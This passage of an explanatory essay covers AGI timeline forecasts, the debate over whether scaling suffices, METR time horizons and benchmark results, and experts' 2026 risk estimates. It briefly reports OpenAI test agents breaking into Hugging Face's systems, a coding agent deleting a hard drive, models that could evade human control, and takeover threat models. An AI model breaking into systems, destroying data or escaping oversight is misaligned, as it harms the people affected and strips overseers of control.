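| AI able to do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Range across the forecasters | Lifland and colleagues |
| AGI by the LEAP definition | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 | If most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists | Forecasting Research Institute |
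| AI more intelligent than people | Within ten years | "Could", with no probability | 24 Chasa |

Vague dates can make two people sound further apart than they are. In March 2024, LeCun estimated that AI would need at least a decade to match people in every field, which means 2034 or later. Hinton's ten years run to 2036. Both could be right if AI reached that level in 2035, although LeCun clearly expects a longer wait.

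### The condition behind 2050

The LEAP dates apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. To get the overall probability of agreement by some year t, one has to multiply:

P(by t) = P(before 2100) × P(by t, if before 2100)

For 2050 this gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the typical expert thinks AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. If probability is spread evenly between the published median of 2050 and the 75% mark in 2065, the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039. These figures are approximate because the medians of the two questions may come from different people.

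The question also tracks the technology only indirectly, because panellists forecast when their colleagues will agree, which could be years after someone builds the system. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* described how the framing of an earlier LEAP question, about what panellists would say, had led to an error. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

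Experts who expect a long wait for AGI can still expect AI to have large effects. The panel also rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. They gave a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average rating rose in both groups.

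### A gap that nearly closes

Most of the apparent 19-year gap between the LEAP superforecasters' date in spring 2026 (2047) and Kokotajlo's (mid-2028) comes from comparing different events. The superforecasters' date was for every desk job, while Kokotajlo's was for software engineering alone. When the institute asked about software, the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028. Kokotajlo still expected more by that date, since a company could hardly replace its engineers with a system that fails one day-long task in five.

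Kokotajlo and the superforecasters disagree mainly about how long AI will take to get from programming to everything else. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecasts were late 2029 for the automated coder and 2030 for AI that matches the best people at virtually everything. He expects automated coders to speed up AI research, which would then produce the other abilities. The superforecasters' median dates for a weaker programming milestone and for AGI are almost two decades apart. Better evidence on whether programming skill carries over to other work would therefore be more useful to them than more debate over the definition of "AGI".

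Mowshowitz and Lifland's group use the same definition of a superhuman AI researcher, so their disagreement is about when one will arrive. Their forecasts lead to very different headlines, but the gap between them may be small. "Likely in 2027" and "under 50%, but not so far under" could mean 55% and 40%.

Some of these numbers are less settled than they look. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After considering each milestone separately, they ended up close to Lifland, with an earlier date for the coder and a later one for AI that beats top experts. They added that their views were not very stable on reflection.

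### Experts who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about a wide range of future events, including a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The superforecasters put the probability at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems achieved it in July 2025. An event with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times, so this one miss could be bad luck.

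A later result makes bad luck a weaker explanation. In the LEAP survey of April 2026, the institute asked experts to forecast the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The length was 1.5 hours at the start, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the highest published result had risen by about 84% of the increase that experts expected by December.

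*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters' skill persists over several years of geopolitical forecasting. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a defender of early dates calls their AI forecasts weak evidence because the organisers selected them for predicting near-term politics, and their forecasts of computing power were very wrong. These are fair reasons to give their forecast of 2047 less weight, but they don't show that the true date is earlier. A forecaster can underestimate AI's test scores and still be right that most jobs involve much more than the tests measure.

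No other group has a clearly better record. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups of experts and finds that all five have come to expect AGI sooner in recent years, and that none of their forecasts seem especially reliable. It treats AGI before 2030 as within the range of expert opinion.

### Why some dates moved later as AI improved

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the intelligence explosion in their *AI 2027* scenario in 2027 because they thought that was the most likely year, though not more likely than not. For example, if someone gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and 45% to later years, 2027 is the most likely single year, but the cumulative probability passes 50% only in 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 when the scenario came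 out, and some co-authors' medians were later. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

The supporting forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive was also conditional. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumed no large catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption and no slowdown by governments or companies. A month later, Lifland changed the model in response to feedback, which lengthened his timelines.

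By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. AI had improved a great deal that year, but a forecaster should still choose a later date if progress is slower than expected. Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed pace. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated that if the length of task AI can complete doubled every 170 days, AI would reliably do month-long tasks in about four years. If those 8.6 doublings took four months each, the rate Pistillo and colleagues report for recent AI progress, they would take less than three years.

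The later dates made news in January 2026, when the *Irish Examiner* ran the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". That month the AI Futures Project published an article to correct what it called common misunderstandings of how its forecasts had changed. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the coder moved earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again and felt somewhat more confident in them, then revised them drastically three months later.

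Revisions in both directions are a better sign than the steady shift to earlier dates in AI Impacts' surveys. But a law based on one month's median would have relied on a date that forecasters had revised by the next quarter.

Company leaders have made bolder forecasts. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Altman, Hassabis and Amodei) had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues note. Anthropic went further and predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this prediction testable, gave it a probability of about 6%, and expressed regret that the company had not made intermediate predictions too. Without them, outsiders have little to check until early 2027, which is now only months away.

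### The revision of November 2026

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. On the company's own benchmark index, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, AI's contribution alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72.

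Lifland and colleagues use that figure, which puts the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though only on this measure and at this company. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave a probability of under 4% to an acceleration that large by November. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

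They checked the new date in several ways. If the recent pace continues without speeding up further, the system arrives by the end of 2027. Extending the growth in how much work Anthropic's AI does gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that workers report gives mid-2028. Among the runs of the group's own model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The methods are less independent than this agreement suggests, because they draw heavily on data from one company. The workers' reports are particularly doubtful. Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered such answers very weak evidence, Infobae reports.

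METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24, within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The benchmark index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also warned that it could be underestimating what comes next if AI takes over more of the research.

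Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying that publishing it would help other developers go faster. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times. A doubled pace also doesn't prove that the acceleration will sustain itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows with a mathematical model that more computing power or human effort can produce rapid progress without a self-sustaining loop.

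Mowshowitz thinks forecasters were wrong to be surprised and should have moved their dates months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI began describing the acceleration. He has a point, but the companies gain from appearing close to a breakthrough, so it was reasonable to give more weight to METR's confirmation than to their announcements.

### Choices that depend on the date

A person who trusts the LEAP medians still has good reason to prepare now, since they imply about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. Governments need years to train inspectors or negotiate a treaty. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how far AI has taken over reviewing research and making decisions about it, and officials could use those reports whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2047. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when the crucial events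 come later.

The date matters much more for a pause. Lifland and colleagues call it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, which is level 4 on the scale of care. They would start with an industry-wide pause and follow it with an international agreement. They don't believe companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they think China could probably steal the method for training one. A LEAP expert could accept both points and still oppose a pause in 2027. If the public would tolerate only one year-long pause, someone who sees an even chance of AI automating all white-collar work before 2028 should want the pause immediately, while someone who expects AGI around 2050 would want to save it until researchers had dangerous systems to study.

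Safety researchers face a similar choice. Short timelines favour securing model weights and improving current control methods, while long ones leave time to train new researchers and look for better methods. For example, a doctoral student who starts in 2027 will probably finish after 2030. That is too late to help with a system that arrives next year, but the student could then work in the field until after 2050.

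A slowdown would also make the November forecast harder to score. If companies paused in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appeared, critics might count the forecast as another missed prediction, even though Lifland and colleagues explicitly assumed no pause.

Better data from inside the companies would help people on both sides of the dispute about dates. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated how fast AI development was accelerating at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anyone who used that report to choose between 2027 and 2050 was therefore relying on an underestimate.

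## Whether scaling is enough: the arguments and the test record

Forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to 2050 partly because researchers disagree about whether today's methods can produce it. Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models while keeping broadly the same methods. Some researchers think this will be enough. Others expect scaling to keep improving AI but think AGI also needs new ideas. A few think language models are the wrong approach at any size.

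### Who holds which view

Amodei comes closest to saying that scaling is enough. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter much less than a few ingredients, such as computing power, the amount and quality of data, and a training objective that keeps working at larger scales. He counts reinforcement learning as such an objective, so he sees its recent success as confirmation.

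Hassabis expects AGI to require both scale and invention. In December 2025 he said that Google DeepMind divided its effort about equally between them, and that AGI might take one or two more breakthroughs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, holds a similar view. He told Patel (2025), in *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that research would now matter more. The Decoder reports that he later clarified that he expects scaling to keep producing improvements without stalling, but thinks "something important" will still be missing.

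François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, also wants new ideas. In a June 2025 talk, he said that developers had enlarged their basic models about 50,000-fold since 2019, which had raised scores on his first test only from zero to about 10%. He credited later gains to systems that adapt while they work on a problem.

Sutton, LeCun and Marcus think language models are the wrong approach, for different reasons. Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that use growing amounts of computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what people would say rather than what would happen, and have no real goal. He wants to scale up systems that learn from their own experience. Marcus, who wants AI to use explicit symbols, has argued for years that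 enlarging neural networks brings diminishing returns.

LeCun called language models a dead end for superintelligence in an interview reported in Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026), but he sees uses for them. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him saying they are becoming "really good at generating code". In Seoul in October, he said they also excel at mathematics, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report. He would keep them in his own design to handle language.

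Sutskever has changed his position the most, since he was one of the best-known believers in scaling when he was at OpenAI. LeCun now concedes more about what language models can do, but he hasn't given up his main point.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as scaling. Amodei treats reinforcement learning as more scaling, while Chollet would count a system that reasons before answering as a new idea. Evidence cannot settle whether scaling is enough if its supporters count every successful invention as a "present method" once companies adopt it, or if sceptics call every improvement a new idea.

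### What a scaling law predicts

The case for scaling began with a regularity in how language models learn. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the cross-entropy loss, the model's average error in predicting text. N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

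Take a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion word fragments of training data. The formula gives:

1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If developers multiply both the weights and the data by ten, the second term falls to 0.038 and the third to 0.086. The loss falls to about 1.81, which halves the part above the floor. Training takes about a hundred times as much computation, because computation is roughly proportional to N × D. Perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty, falls from about 6.9 to 6.1, and its floor is 5.4.

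The improvement is therefore predictable, but each further gain takes more resources. The constants are less certain, since the research group Epoch AI arrived at different ones in a 2024 re-analysis. LeCun estimates that all the text publicly available on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion word fragments, IT之家 reports. By the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 30 trillion would have a loss of about 1.76.

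### Why a lower loss is not an ability

The loss is an average over all the words in a text, most of which have little to do with whether the model can solve a problem. Suppose a proof depends on 20 key words, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It gets all 20 right in 12% of attempts. If its accuracy on those words rises to 99%, it gets all 20 right in 82% of attempts. But if only one word in a hundred is a key word, the average loss falls by only about 0.001. A large change in ability can therefore appear as a tiny change in the loss.

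A lower loss can also reflect skills that nobody wanted. A perfect predictor of human text would reproduce mistakes wherever people tend to make them. So a company can use a scaling law to forecast how well its next model will predict text, but it still has to test what the model can do.

### Three places to spend computing power

The formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have used more and more computing power for two other things.

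One approach is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This doesn't require more internet text, but it depends on a reliable way to check answers, so it is harder to apply to tasks like business strategy, where nobody can score an answer in a few seconds.

The other is computation at the time of use. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance that at least one is right, but the user still needs a way to recognise which one.

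These kinds of scaling aren't equally effective. In 2025 Ord concluded from OpenAI's published charts that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning helped as much as a tenfold increase in computation at the time of use. Increasing computation at the time of use costs less to start but adds to the cost of every answer. Anyone who says scaling is slowing down or speeding up should therefore specify which kind. Sutskever's doubts in 2025 were mainly about pretraining, so progress in 2026 doesn't refute them if it came from something else.

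### LeCun's case against learning from text

LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because a four-year-old has already taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from nearly all public text. Those models train on 20 to 30 trillion word fragments of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly two megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes.

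The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than he suggests, because a count of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second closely resembles what it saw the second before, while a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation into a few megabytes. People blind from birth also reach full human intelligence without any visual data. And leading models now learn from images and the results of their own actions as well as from text.

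His other argument is that a model can't predict the physical world the way it predicts words. A language has a limited number of words, so a model can give each one a probability, but the physical world is continuous, and nobody can list every possible next moment. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, a Taiwanese report on a 2026 interview, gives his example of pushing an open bottle full of water. A person knows it may tip over but can't predict the direction, let alone every reflection in the glass. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore predicts an abstract summary of what will happen and leaves out details that don't matter.

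The same report describes a typical failure in which many language models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away because it was so close, even though the car has to be there. LeCun thinks such mistakes show that the models repeat patterns in language without simulating what an action would do. He also points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

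LeCun's examples are good evidence of what models get wrong at a given time, but he has been too quick to call such failures permanent. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, ChatGPT could correctly say what happens to the object.

LeCun's own approach has a much shorter record. 鉅亨網 reports that LeWorldModel, a JEPA system with only 15 million weights, succeeded in 96% of its attempts at Push-T, in which a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. It also planned up to about 50 times as fast as earlier methods. These results are impressive for such a small system, but pushing one block is much simpler than driving a car. LeCun has given his critics one date to check, predicting that by early 2027 everyone would see the need for a new approach,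 although he didn't expect a finished solution by then.

### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun has also argued since 2023 that language models can't stay reliable over long answers. A model produces one word fragment after another, and each depends on those before it. If every step has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and it can never get back, the chance that n steps are all correct is:

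(1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of success is about 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun said this problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

The formula is correct if errors are independent and permanent. But a model can correct some of its mistakes, especially if it can run a program and read the error message. If it corrects a share c of its errors, the chance of success is (1 − e(1 − c))^n. When e is 1% and the model corrects nine errors in ten, its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Over 1,000 steps, it is back to 37%. Correction at this rate makes the reachable task ten times longer, but a model that works for days needs to correct nearly all its errors.

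Mathematics shows how much a good check can do. If each of the 17 million lines in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a one-in-a-million chance of an error that nobody could correct, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million. The proof checker Lean checks the steps, so Alpöge and Claude could find and repair errors, but a lawyer who asks a model for a long contract has no equivalent tool.

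Errors can also make further errors more likely, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that models doing long but simple tasks made more mistakes when the preceding text contained some of their own. Making the models larger didn't solve this, but models trained to reason before answering were much less affected. This is good evidence against both LeCun's claim that only a major redesign could help and the idea that size alone would.

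### METR's time horizons

METR has measured how the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has grown. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve of a model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length, called the 50% time horizon, is the time a person needs for the task, not the time the model spends on it.

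The table uses METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and its later results. The last column reverses LeCun's formula to give the error rate that would produce each horizon if every minute of human work carried the same risk of an uncorrected mistake.

| Model | Released or evaluated | 50% time horizon | Implied error rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 18% |
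| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 0.10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | At most 0.07% |

By this rough calculation, the rate of uncorrected errors fell by a factor of about 190 between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. LeCun's formula still applied, but he had treated the error rate as nearly fixed, and developers reduced it very quickly.

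The formula also predicts how success should fall as tasks get longer. If the error rate is constant, a model's 80% horizon should be about 32% of its 50% horizon. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so its 50% horizon should have been about 9.6 hours. METR estimated it to be at least 16 hours. The model therefore did better on long tasks than a constant error rate would imply. It may have recovered from mistakes, but the same pattern would appear if some long tasks were easy for it and others impossible.

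METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks can't measure such long horizons well, so the figure for Mythos is only a lower bound. In March 2026 METR also found that its modelling assumptions had inflated some recent values by up to 20%. An error of that size hardly matters beside a 200-fold increase, but it does matter when comparing two models released a few months apart. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, and METR chose tasks with clear goals that it could score, so the result doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for two days.

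### Three tests that fell quickly

ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a hidden rule and has to apply it to a new grid. When Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released the test in March 2025, the best models scored in the low single digits.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people with no preparation can solve every game, while the best models scored below 1% at launch.

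Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 contains mathematics problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50. The launch score and the latest score therefore come from slightly different tests.

| Test | Best score near launch | Intermediate result | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
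| ARC-AGI-2 | Low single digits, March 2025 | 37.6%, Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 90.4%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37%, March 2026 (later revised to 0.5%) | 30.2%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives both results for that model. After the test in September, Astra also solved the one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set exhausted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, which is a reason to confirm the result on problems OpenAI has never seen.

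The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low, but the test penalizes extra actions heavily. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes how ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, and squares the ratio. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%, not 10%, so a model can complete a level and still score close to zero. But ARC Prize also planned to stop models after five times the human number of actions, so any completed level would earn at least 4%. With that limit, the best model's total of 0.37% means it completed levels worth at most about 9% of the marks.

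GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called this result both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and calculated that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend held.

### One model, two scores

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next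 and compress long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning generally helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with OpenAI's. With OpenAI's harness and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points above its best Standard score. Better memory raised scores more than extra reasoning did, and it was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

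News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. OpenAI had complained in July about the Standard harness, which then discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the gain from retaining that reasoning and compressing old text.

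Both harnesses have a reasonable use. A researcher comparing models needs the same conditions for all of them. A bank that wants to know what a criminal could do with Astra needs the higher score, because the criminal can use the better software too. Neither harness gives the model the solution to a game, unlike an earlier harness that people wrote for one particular game. The Decoder reports that with the earlier harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

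### What the record refutes

The results refute the prediction that progress would soon stop. In March 2022 Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Some of his criticisms of unreliability still hold, but systems based on deep learning have since mastered tests designed to be difficult.

ARC Prize also admits that it got a prediction wrong. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, its staff expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won. At maximum effort with OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players, but the result still clearly contradicts the prediction.

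Astra wrote down the objects, rules and planned moves in a compact notation of its own, then used these notes to work out what its actions would do. ARC Prize concludes that Astra can build causal models of unfamiliar environments, which is close to what LeCun says language models can't do. This weakens his claim, but a narrower form survives because each game has fixed rules and a limited set of moves, unlike handling a bottle of water.

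ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI, and other tests support its caution. Although the score on unfamiliar games rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, The Next Web reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same score on its general index as the model it replaced. Astra got worse at some tasks, including a set of economically useful ones.

### Why scaling may not deserve all the credit

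To show that scaling alone produced these results, researchers would need to enlarge a model, change nothing else and measure the difference. When companies release new models, they instead change the training data, the reinforcement learning, the design and the harness together, and rarely say how much computing power each received. Anthropic has not explained how Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, and The Decoder suggests specially prepared data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes.

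Astra may also have a new design. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used "recurrent depth", which loops the model's calculations through some of the same layers several times before it produces the next word. This alarmed safety researchers, because more of the reasoning happens in numbers that people can't read. Pachocki and colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka thinks a looped model may need to write out fewer reasoning steps, but says a larger ordinary model would have the same effect. If he is right, looping is a new idea that works by adding computation, so both Amodei and Chollet could cite it in support of their views.

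Small models provide better evidence that performance doesn't depend on size alone. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a network with about 7 million weights, which scored roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In September 2026, Cognizant's laboratory reached 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with 75 million weights. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that training the model and generating its answers took just over four hours on a single chip. The model's designers preserved the two-dimensional layout of the grids, which a language model normally reads as a string of symbols.

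The small model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, however, and it can't write an email or a program. A good design can replace an enormous amount of computing power on one narrow kind of problem, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so for everything a frontier model does. The evidence best fits the view that scale and new ideas both matter, but it can't show whether the ideas still missing are small adjustments or something as fundamental as Sutskever suspects.

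### Does a view on scaling predict a view on care?

Researchers' opinions of language models do not determine how strictly they want AI regulated. Marcus and LeCun both have a low opinion of language models, but Marcus signed the pause letter and proposed an international agency for AI, while LeCun refused to sign.

Marcus and LeCun also agree that the models are unreliable. LeCun calls language models inherently unsafe, according to 鉅亨網, and mentions a coding agent that deleted the contents of a hard drive. Marcus sees this unreliability as a reason to regulate the products people already use, while LeCun wants to build something else and trusts engineers and customers to reject what doesn't work. Their views on how carefully AI should be developed therefore depend more on how far they trust companies than on whether they trust scaling.

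The same holds among people who expect more from present methods. Amodei would slow down if the whole industry did, and Hassabis wants a standards body with rules proportionate to the risk. The AAAI survey can't settle the matter because its totals don't show how many respondents both doubted scaling and opposed a halt.

A view on scaling matters more for what form care should take than for whether care is needed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold makes sense if dangerous abilities come mainly from large training runs. If a clever design can produce them with much less computation, a small developer could stay below the threshold and still build something dangerous.

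Pachocki's proposal to pace AI by cross-entropy has a similar weakness. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without lowering its cross-entropy, and a new harness doesn't change that number. Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% with the same weights, and so the same cross-entropy. Regulators who used such a measure would also have to test what each model can do with the best software available to its users.

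## How large the danger is: stated probabilities and the incidents of 2026

A test score measures what an AI system can do, but not how likely it is to cause a disaster. In 2026 several leading researchers put that likelihood at around 10% or more, while LeCun saw nothing to worry about. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems, and the two sides draw very different lessons from the incident.

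### Who has said what

Hinton gave his latest figure in September 2026, when he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was a reasonable guess at the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Calling the figure reasonable is a weaker claim than making it his own forecast, and he added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% over the same period.

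Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September but speaks only for himself, gave more precise figures that month: a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In his November lectures he called the risk of an AI takeover high but said that any number would be subjective. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with anyone who tried to stop them as powerless as one person against the US military. He would expect roughly even odds of a takeover if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

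In 2023, Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of statements on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In March 2026, he told Canada's House of Commons that it was unacceptable to deploy models that could evade human control and warned that such models were on the horizon.

LeCun gives no figure, but he told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He used the phrase "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, although the headline applied it to extinction. In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), a Korean news report. Marcus is between the two camps. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru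 din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report, he worries that AI could worsen the threat from cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term.

| Person | Date | Event | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
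| Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | Not clearly stated | About 50% |
| Amodei | 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None | 10–25% |
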